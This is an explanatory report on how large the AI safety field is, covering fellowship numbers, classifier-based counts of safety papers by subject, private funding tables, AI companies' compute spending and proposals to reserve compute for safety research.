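The number of people trying to enter the field has grown faster than the number of jobs. By one estimate from spring 2026, between 2,000 and 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year. These programmes typically pair a newcomer with an experienced researcher for a few weeks or months, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Roughly 15 to 20 other fellowships focus on policy and governance, and they probably train several hundred people a year.

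These numbers are hard to reconcile with an estimate of 1,100 people in the field. MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, reports that 80% of the people who attended before 2025 later worked on AI safety, and that 10% founded organisations in the field. If 80% of all 2026 fellows did the same, they would add at least 1,600 people and more than double the field in one year.

The 2025 count may have been much too low, in which case fellows have more places to go. Some people also attend two or three programmes, so the number of fellowships overstates the number of fellows. The most likely explanation is that 80% is too high for the average programme. MATS is prestigious and can choose applicants who already intend to stay, while many of the newer fellowships are short or remote.

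Organisations complain that they cannot find the people they need. They have plenty of junior applicants but few senior researchers to supervise them, so they hire only juniors who can work with little guidance. A good research manager would let an organisation take on several more people, as would a good head of operations, who handles contracts, hiring and budgets. Few programmes train people to run operations, however. Adding a thousand fellows could therefore produce much less research than the increase in FTEs would suggest.

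Some recent programmes are aimed at experienced people instead. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory for people outside the usual routes into AI research, added two in the autumn. One is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the other is a residency of six weeks to six months at Anthropic for established technical leaders. Most programmes in the directory still require neither a doctorate nor published research in machine learning.

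## How much of published AI research is about it?

AI safety accounts for between 2% and 8% of published AI research, depending on the years and publications counted and the definition used. Nobody has directly measured how much of that work is about controlling systems more capable than people, but a rough estimate is 0.4% of papers at the leading conferences.

A count of papers includes work by some of the university researchers whom headcounts miss. But it gives a minor variation on someone else's method the same weight as a discovery, and it leaves out unpublished research.

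### A classifier for the world's AI articles

The widest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that tracks research output. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023. Annual output grew by 312%, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research because the rest of the field was growing too. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, found about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022 and also put the share at 2%. Safety articles averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles in general.

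To count safety articles, ETO defined them as work whose main aim is to make AI systems do their jobs properly in real-world use, with "minimal adverse side effects". It calls the subject "young, quickly evolving, and poorly defined", which is close to Yampolskiy's complaint about the control problem.

ETO's definition is broad. A paper on stopping a credit-scoring system from discriminating by race counts, because ETO assumes that the system's designers did not intend it to break the law. Papers on explaining an AI system's decisions or training the people who use it also count. A paper on how to make an AI system follow utilitarian principles probably counts, but one arguing that utilitarianism is the best moral theory probably doesn't. ETO leaves out general improvements in accuracy, the use of AI to prevent crime and most work on privacy. It also leaves out indirect effects, such as whether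 widespread use of AI might destabilise governments.

The definition is broad but still misses some work on the control problem. It normally excludes research agendas and is less likely to cover papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for later research. Many attempts to define the control problem would therefore not count.

CSET staff applied the definition to a sample of articles by hand and revised the definition as they went. ETO then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept those with a precision of at least 74%. It used the rules to label a much larger set of articles, trained a classifier on those labels, and ran the classifier on all the English-language AI articles in its collection. ETO warns that the classifier produces some false positives and that people should treat the totals as estimates.

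An older CSET study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), gives a better idea of what such a broad category contains. It calls AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all". Using a map that groups papers by their citations, Toner and Acharya found eight groups with a lot of safety research, containing 15,197 papers in all. The largest group, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. In a well-known case, researchers altered a photo of a school bus too slightly for people to notice, and an image classifier became confident that it was an ostrich. Such research matters for self-driving cars, but it isn't about the control problem, since nobody worries that an image classifier will resist being switched off.

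In 2026, ETO extended its data to cover 2019 to 2024. Its *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. On these figures, nearly 3% of AI articles are about safety.

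The rise from 2% to 3% may not be real, because ETO also revised its underlying data. The previous edition attributed 30% of 45,000 articles to American authors, or about 13,500. Replacing 2018 with 2024, when more articles were published, should have increased that number, but it fell by about 1,700. The revision must therefore have removed or reassigned many articles. In the new data, American output grew by only 66% between 2019 and 2024, while China's grew by 365% and India's by 1,481%.

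### Three leading conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 study, uses a narrower definition and a much smaller set of papers. It covers the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the most prestigious machine-learning conferences. The researchers used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. ETO would count much of the reliability and fairness research as safety, but this study does not. The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

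| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The missing NeurIPS papers probably make little difference to the 2026 share, since the three conferences have had similar shares. Yampolskiy guessed that about 1% of people at a large conference attend a safety workshop. That was close to safety's share of papers in 2020, when he first made his argument, but by 2026 the share was about eight times his guess.

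The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects.

| Subject | What it involves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a neural network | 657 |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as people intend | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Resisting inputs designed to cause failure | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their weaknesses | 286 |
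| Safeguards | Adding filters and other protections | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising work that people cannot easily check | 164 |
| Scheming and deception | Studying models that hide what they are doing | 34 |
| Agent foundations | Developing the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems | 27 |
| Control | Limiting the harm a misaligned model could do | 9 |
| Model organisms | Making models that misbehave, in order to study them | 5 |
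| Seven other subjects | Tests for dangerous capabilities, monitoring, policy and others | 192 |

Most of the new papers come from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. The researchers searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a connection to one of them. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did, or 16%. Papers with a connection increased 30-fold, while papers without one increased about 200-fold, from 4 to 804. The 16% is a minimum, because the researchers' list of organisations was limited and they think they missed about 10% of affiliations. Even so, it supports the objection that a headcount based on safety organisations leaves out many people.

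The study also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears. A language model classified every paper without reading the full text, and safety is hard to separate from reliability.

A separate count suggests that the growth is real. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences to find out whether safety research addresses harm to Black communities. The share of papers about safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, close to the 6.1% that the three-conference study found for 2025. Silva checked the results by running a second language model on a sample, and the two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research.

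The agreement between the two studies is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both used DeepSeek language models with similar definitions of safety and could easily share the same mistakes. Their agreement makes a fluke in either result unlikely, but gives someone who thinks the definition is wrong no more reason to accept it.

### Why the broader definition gives a smaller share

ETO defines safety research much more broadly than the conference study does, yet its estimate is lower, at 2% compared with 4.2%. The main reason is that the two figures cover different years. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference study, 91% appeared in 2024 or later, after the period covered by ETO's 2% figure. From 2019 to 2023, the three conferences accepted 22,661 papers, of which 215, or 0.9%, were about safety. ETO's broader definition therefore gives about twice the conference share for nearly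 the same years. ETO's newer data also give a higher share, nearly 3% for 2019 to 2024, compared with 1.9% at the conferences.

The two studies also divide by different totals. ETO's two million AI articles include applied work, such as a hospital team's paper on training a model to find tumours in scans, which would usually appear in a medical journal and not at ICLR. Silva notes that machine-learning and language-processing conferences host most peer-reviewed technical safety research, so a count limited to such conferences covers the venues where safety papers are most common.

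The share of AI research counted as safety depends heavily on the definition, even when the papers are the same. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for keywords, then had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, including 2,874 that matched only safety keywords, or 2.8% of all the papers searched. Silva compared 1,882 papers that this study had classed as safety with her own classification, which put only 27% of them in safety, 31% in reliability and explanation, and 32% in general machine learning, in some cases because they used safety vocabulary in another sense.

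A count based on keywords also gives a different trend. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts papers on "responsible AI", a category that includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. Its share at the large general conferences has stayed near 8% since 2019, while the conference study's figure for safety alone rose from 0.3% to 6.1%. Stanford HAI also found 641 papers on security and safety at six conferences in 2025, fewer than the 744 that the language model found at only three of them. This may be because the keywords miss newer kinds of safety research, such as studies of what happens inside language models, which a model reading the abstract would recognise.

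### Work on systems more capable than people

The subjects in the conference study allow a rough estimate of how many papers are about controlling systems more capable than people, although none of these studies counts them directly. Scalable oversight is about supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for their supervisors to check. Research on scheming, control and model organisms deals with systems that might work against the people in charge of them, and agent foundations includes much of the theory of how very capable systems would behave. Together, these five subjects account for 239 papers, or 10% of the safety papers and 0.4% of all papers in the study. In Silva's data, they account for 169 papers, or 0.2% of all papers.

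These figures could easily be too high. Scalable oversight accounts for 164 of the 239 papers, and some of those may be about cheaper ways to grade a chatbot's answers, which would be useful even if AI never improved. Without scalable oversight, 75 papers are left, or 0.13%.

These figures could also be too low, because each paper is counted only under its main subject. Someone who hopes to read a superintelligence's plans before it acts will probably publish under interpretability, and someone who hopes to give it good values will probably publish under alignment training. Counting every paper in those two subjects as well would bring the total to 1,353, or 2.4%. The plausible range is therefore about 0.1% to 2.4%. Whether a paper in those two subjects should count depends mostly on why somebody wrote it, which the abstract may not mention.

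An earlier project, the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, tried to select research by whether it was motivated by the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. One of its compilers thought that papers by Dan Hendrycks, a well-known safety researcher, were borderline because the work would have happened even without that motive. Judging motive takes knowledge of the field and some guesswork. The conference study considered scoring papers by their relevance to existential risk, but decided that language models were poor at judging it and that people could disagree too.

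Silva reaches a much lower number by counting only 28 papers, on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk, as research on catastrophic risk. This is too strict because it leaves out scalable oversight, agent foundations and any interpretability research done to prevent a catastrophe. But in Silva's data, agent foundations, the most theoretical work, barely grew, from six papers in 2020 to about eight in 2025. The total number of safety papers grew 38-fold over that period, so the share on agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

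Conference papers may be a particularly bad guide to this part of the subject, since much of it appears on blogs and forums, as Christiano's definition of alignment did. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, which its creator built by starting with about 350 and looking for others that cited at least three of them. This method also misses most blog posts. The creator thought that most of the papers were not substantive and that academics had written most of them to advance their careers. One reader added that many people work only on "local alignment", the alignment of more limited systems, in the hope that it will eventually help with superintelligence.

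### What the AI companies publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the companies most likely to need a solution to the control problem soon, so several researchers have tried to measure how much of their research is about safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, by these three companies, Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. Between January 2020 and March 2025, the five companies produced 383 papers on safety and reliability, about 15% of their total, and the universities produced 795, about 12% of theirs. The published figures don't make clear whether the totals for generative AI already include the safety papers. If they do, the shares are 18% and 13%. Both shares are well above those at conferences, partly because the definition of safety includes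 reliability and bias and the total excludes AI that isn't generative.

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tracked the share of safety work in each of the three companies' research. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications list, and had a language model judge from the titles alone whether each was about safety. The share had risen at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, but had fallen steadily at Anthropic, which has a reputation as the most safety-conscious of the three.

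Finke was cautious about what this meant, and readers found further problems. Anthropic puts many of its safety results on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, so a few more or fewer in any year would change the trend. DeepMind is also hard to compare with the other two, because a blog post for the public differs from an entry in a list of papers.

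The most serious objection, raised by a reader, is that the companies don't publish most of their research on making language models more capable. Suppose a company completes 100 research projects in a year, 10 on safety and 90 on capabilities. If it publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the others, safety makes up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its research. If it publishes 8 safety projects and 30 capabilities projects the next year, the published share falls to 21%, even if its researchers are doing the same work as before. Finke suggests that something like this may have happened at Anthropic, where the people who build its products may simply have become more vocal. DeepMind also freely publishes research in other sciences, which lowers its share of safety papers but is not evidence about its work on language models.

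Companies hold back safety research too. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists several reasons: a safety technique may also make a model more useful to competitors, publishing a defence may help attackers get round it, and writing a paper takes time. The study found 80 safety papers by the three companies between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving the human feedback used in training, 24% were about interpretability, and none were about controlling a model that its developer does not trust. However, a reader commenting on the study estimated that its data left out about half of DeepMind's papers on one kind of interpretability. The missing papers had neither the title keywords nor the company website links used in the search.

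Published papers therefore probably exaggerate how much of the companies' research is about safety. The same bias affects the figures for the whole field, since neither ETO nor the conference study can count unpublished capabilities research. The bias may also be growing. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on an index of AI companies' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in what they disclose about training data and computing power. The companies could settle the question for their own research by reporting how many hours their researchers spend on safety.

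## How much money and computing power does it get?

Private funders of AI safety expect to give away about $1.85 billion in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, the four largest cloud companies were on course in June to spend more than $650 billion on AI infrastructure during the year. Many of the safety grants have little to do with controlling superhuman machines, and much of the infrastructure will not help build them. Neither figure shows what AI companies spend on their own safety research, which may exceed the giving of any private funder except the largest.

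### Private funders

The best public list is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online grant platform. Manifund revised it on 1 November, using public grant databases where it could and its best guesses elsewhere.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Formerly Open Philanthropy | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
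| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | European fund with over a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds started by Jaan Tallinn | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | New grant rounds with several donors | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
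| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | German investor's fund | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | Grant platform | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | about 570 | about 1,850 |

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gave 72% of the 2025 total and accounts for 54% of the total expected for 2026. If Tuna and Moskovitz lost interest, the field would lose most of its private funding.

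The growth is recent, and not all smaller funders shared in it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organised $33 million of grants in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, then nearly doubled its total in 2026 after Moskovitz joined Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as a second donor. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. Longview's giving to AI safety more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. Manifund's Trace database lists $3.5 billion of AI safety funding since 2007 from more than 800 funders. The total expected for 2026 alone is more than half that.

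### What the $1.85 billion includes

Some money appears in the table twice. For example, Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. But even if every dollar in the BlueDot, Manifund and Lightcone Commons rows were a duplicate, removing those rows would lower the total by only $64 million, or about 3.5%.

The forecasts are a bigger problem. In the autumn, Coefficient's public databases showed about $287 million of relevant grants for 2026. They left out $160 million for the organisation Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research (a pioneer of AI control in the narrow sense), and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. These bring the known total to about $527 million, a little over half the expected $1 billion. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising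 more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", but had not published a list of them by November. Astralis had mobilised just over $60 million by August.

Replacing those three forecasts with the smaller amounts lowers the 2026 total to about $1.2 billion, still more than twice the 2025 total. This estimate may be too low, because funders often publish grants months after making them. It may also be too high, because it includes Longview's $200 million, a target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.

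Several rows also cover more than AI safety. Coefficient's billion is for catastrophic risks in general, including engineered pandemics. Macroscopic's $100 million also pays for its work on animal welfare and democracy. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme covers biological threats, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people, as well as the safety of AI models.

Even the money for AI safety pays for much besides research. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training programmes, events and career advice. More than half of the $9.15 million that BlueDot has given out went to people changing careers. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws and speed limits on AI development. Such work may well help people keep control of AI, and a global ban on superintelligence would require lawyers and diplomats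 more than mathematicians. But the $1.85 billion is far from being purely a research budget.

Few funders set money aside for the control problem itself. The Corrigibility Research Fund is a small programme that does, supporting research on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. Its first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, and it has since awarded $75,000 in prizes for existing work. The combined $207,000 is about 0.01% of the expected total for 2026. Larger funders also pay for related work, so this figure doesn't cover all funding for the problem, but it gives an idea of how little is set aside specifically for it.

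Government money is mostly missing from the table. The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million, but its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, and nobody has published how much each contributed. Adding the whole fund as government spending would count some private money twice. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control. Governments also pay safety researchers directly, and those salaries don't appear in lists of grants. The UK institute alone had 50 technical staff in the 2025 headcount.

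### What the companies spend

Anthropic first disclosed its finances in detail on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. It spent $8.945 billion on compute (computing power) and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). In those six months, its revenue was $16.3 billion and its operating loss was $693 million. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that will convert into shares, not money spent (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026).

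The sums have grown since. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion and that the company has committed to buying $895.4 billion of compute. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter article by Cape Fear Advisors, summarises leaked accounts showing that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025, against revenue of $13.07 billion. Close to half of that money went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

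A company's total costs overstate its spending on capabilities research, since much of the money pays for answering customers' questions. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from Anthropic's accounts that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% or more, about $6.5 billion, went on research, developing models, free users and the company's own use of its products. Other estimates that Gan collects put research and development at about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, and at about half of OpenAI's, down from three quarters in 2024.

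The cloud companies' $650 billion is an even looser measure. It pays for data centres that will run for years and serve banks and online shops as well as AI companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs, estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

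### Two ratios and their problems

The ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending depends on what counts as each. The table below uses the full $1.85 billion for the wide definition of safety and a tenth of it for the narrow definition, which covers only work on controlling systems more capable than people. The tenth is an assumption, based on that subject's rough share of safety papers at the three leading conferences. Nobody has checked whether its share of the money is similar.

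The wide definition of capabilities spending is what the cloud companies spend. The narrow definition is only Anthropic's spending on compute for purposes other than serving paying customers, estimated by doubling the figure for the first half of 2026.

| Dollars of capabilities spending per dollar of safety spending | All expected AI safety grants ($1.85 billion) | A tenth of those grants ($185 million) |
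|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' AI infrastructure ($650 billion) | about 350 | about 3,500 |
| Anthropic's compute not used for paying customers ($13 billion) | about 7 | about 70 |

The ratio of 350 to 1 is too high for frontier research as a whole, because it compares research grants with buildings that mostly serve other purposes. The ratio of 7 to 1 compares only one company with every private funder in the world, and would grow several times if OpenAI, Google and the rest were included. The true figure must lie between the two, probably in the tens.

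All four ratios leave out what the companies themselves spend on safety. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If 6% of the $6.5 billion went to safety, that would be about $390 million in six months, nearly as much as Coefficient gave in all of 2025. Counting a full year of safety spending at that rate would lower the ratio of 7 to 1 to less than 5 to 1.

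This calculation is uncertain. The $6.5 billion includes free users, so the research budget must be smaller, and one week in July may not represent the first half of the year. Gan notes that the 6% depended on best-effort labels. According to Anthropic's filing, the company plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so it may not know the annual figure either. The estimate also excludes salaries, and a few well-paid safety researchers could cost a company more than their experiments do.

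The AI companies have given little money to external safety research, at least through their joint fund. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, set up an AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. The fund announced its latest grants in December 2025 and now seems to be winding down.

### Promises of computing power

Compute has one advantage over money as a measure of effort because outsiders can check it. Large computers use a lot of electricity and leave records of what they run. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Several people have therefore proposed that companies reserve a fixed share of their compute for safety.

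OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligence. The pledge didn't include compute acquired later, so its share of the total would shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, the promised amount would equal 1.25% of its compute after four years.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, before the first of those four years was over. Both of its leaders had already left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get the compute it needed.

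Later proposals are more demanding, though some concern budgets and others compute. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, and a monthly limit on risk. Six AI and chip companies made an agreement with the White House in September 2026 that requires them to monitor their models and accept independent audits, but Gan points out that it reserves no compute for safety.

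Anthropic's 6% is well below a third. But according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company says the share does not measure its total effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. This is a fair point, since reading a model's transcripts for signs of deception takes far fewer chips than training its successor. It also means that requiring a minimum share of compute could lead a company to waste chips on safety projects that do not need them.

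A minimum share would also need an auditor who can tell safety research from capabilities research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job its chips run, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the result. In their illustration of a company at full speed, 66% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to checking for misuse and 4% to research with no effect on capabilities, while 7% sits idle. In their illustration of a company that has agreed to slow down, capabilities research falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%.

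Dean and Larsen count any job as capabilities research if it makes models any more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This rule stops a company from relabelling its ordinary research as safety work, but it also penalises some of the most valuable safety research, such as teaching a model to follow instructions reliably, which makes it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen think good auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. In their first illustration, research with no effect on capabilities gets 4% of compute, so if the 6% is also a share of all compute, the error could be larger than that whole category. An audit might then show that a company had slowed down without showing whether it was doing any safety research.

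### Taking compute from customers or from research

When a company gives safety research more compute, it has less for other work, at least until it buys more. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a mathematical model of where the extra compute for safety should come from. In the model, a company starts with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Over 18 months, the company's compute doubles every six months, and its AI progresses from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything.

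People may permanently lose control of the AI along the way. In the model, the danger at any moment is

danger per month = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of keeping a model of a given capability in use, k is the danger of each further step in capability, and S is the company's stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress means more months of exposure to h but gives S more time to grow. H is the total danger over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

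Half of the company's safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from sources such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute, so if s is the safety share, the rate of learning compared with the starting rate is

½ + ½ √(s / 5%)

Raising safety research's share of compute from 5% to 20% increases the rate of learning by half. The speed of capabilities research also scales with the square root of its compute, so halving its share reduces its speed to about 71%. Because total compute keeps growing, this delays the end of the period by only about four months.

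Gan then asks how far the company can reduce the risk if customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months. If all the compute for safety is taken from serving customers, and the shares stay constant, safety can have 14.8% of compute, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. The probability falls to 51% if the company instead starts with more than a third of its compute on safety and gradually reduces that share. Starting high works better because knowledge gained in the first month protects people in all the later ones, and because customers lose less while the models are still weak. The best plan Gan found that also cuts capabilities research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point.

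Whether the company should also take compute from capabilities research depends on how much of its compute customers can use once the AI is finished and no longer needs improving. If customers can use all the compute that this frees, they lose a lot when the AI is finished late, so it is better to take compute from them now. If they can't use it, they lose little from a delay, and the company should slow its capabilities research as well. Research should give up compute only if customers can use less than 63.5% of the company's total compute after completion.

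The initial split of compute can also change the answer. If capabilities research starts with more than 64% of compute, slowing it is the smaller sacrifice however much compute customers can use later. Gan applies this to Anthropic, which used at least 73% of its compute for purposes other than serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, and concludes that it should get extra safety compute by slowing capabilities research. That conclusion is shaky because the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use of its own products, and Gan acknowledges that research's share could be below 64%. The equivalent figure for 2025 was 62%, which would have given the opposite answer.

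Gan makes clear that the model's results depend on its assumptions. The 75% starting risk comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a twelve-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%, which assumes that safety research works rather well. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the best customer-funded plan lowers it to 14%, and the choice of who should provide the funding stays the same. But that choice depends on how quickly extra compute loses its value to customers, which Gan calls a decision about how to value their services, not an estimate.

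The most important assumption in the main version is that the danger ends when the AI reaches its final level, perhaps because a very capable AI that people still control can help to align its successors. When Gan lets the danger continue afterwards in one variation, a plan with the same limit on customers' losses leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%. Since the control problem is mainly about the period after AI systems surpass people, many researchers would want to see that variation worked out in more detail before using the main version to set policy.

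### When AI systems do the research

Compute matters more as AI systems do more of the research. At Anthropic, the AI model Claude led about 26% of research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. People still supervised all of it. But a company that wants more research done can increasingly start more AI agents instead of hiring more staff, and both the agents and the experiments they run need chips.

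Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes a simple formula for this, which Ryan Greenblatt proposed:

progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Research needs both people to think of experiments worth running and compute to run them. Ten times the labour with the same compute makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast.

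If agents eventually do all the labour, both parts of the formula, labour and experiments, will depend on compute. Suppose that every research team splits its chips between agents and experiments in the same proportion. Doubling a team's compute then doubles both its labour and its experiments, so its progress doubles too. A safety team with 6% of the compute would have 6% of the research capacity, however many people it employed. A team's share of compute would therefore be a much better measure of its effort than its number of researchers.

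The formula describes progress in AI software, and nobody has shown that safety research follows it. Some safety problems may depend on a single good idea that no number of experiments would replace. People also have to judge whether an agent's safety research is good, and if they check it by hand, their time will limit how much they can use. Anthropic's agents used about 12% of the company's research and development compute in the July week, so experiments and training still use most of it.

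Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of compute would slow automated research. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, thinks it might not do so until late in an "intelligence explosion" of the kind Good described. Epoch AI answers that if thinking and experiments each depend on the other, progress from better software alone will stall for lack of chips. Tadepalli's estimate is closer to Epoch AI's view. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also have bought them more compute, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half. He sees this as a reason to favour rules that limit research compute.

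If Epoch AI and Tadepalli are right, researchers outside the companies will find it hard to keep up. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised British researchers compute worth $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, compared with the rough estimate of almost $800 million for Anthropic's safety compute.

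## How have funders judged whether more money would help?

Funders have mostly judged that more money would help people keep control of AI, but they have based that judgment more on the size of the danger and the shortage of people working on it than on evidence that the problem can be solved. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made AI risk a priority in 2016 even though its director's main doubt was whether early work would achieve anything. Ten years later it expected to give about a billion dollars in a year, and it complained mainly that it had too few staff to give the money away.

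### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Many of these funders compare problems by their scale, neglectedness and tractability. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* uses the same three criteria to compare AI with causes such as infectious disease and factory farming. They can be written as ratios:

- Scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
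- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

When the three are multiplied together, the percentages cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar.

An extra $1 million would have increased private funders' 2025 total of about $570 million by 0.18%, but would increase the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 by only 0.05%. If returns diminish logarithmically, each doubling of funding produces the same amount of progress, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total funding. An extra dollar in 2026 would then do 31% as much good as in 2025 (570 ÷ 1,850), unless scale or tractability changed. It would do as much good as in 2025 only if scale multiplied by tractability were 3.2 times higher.

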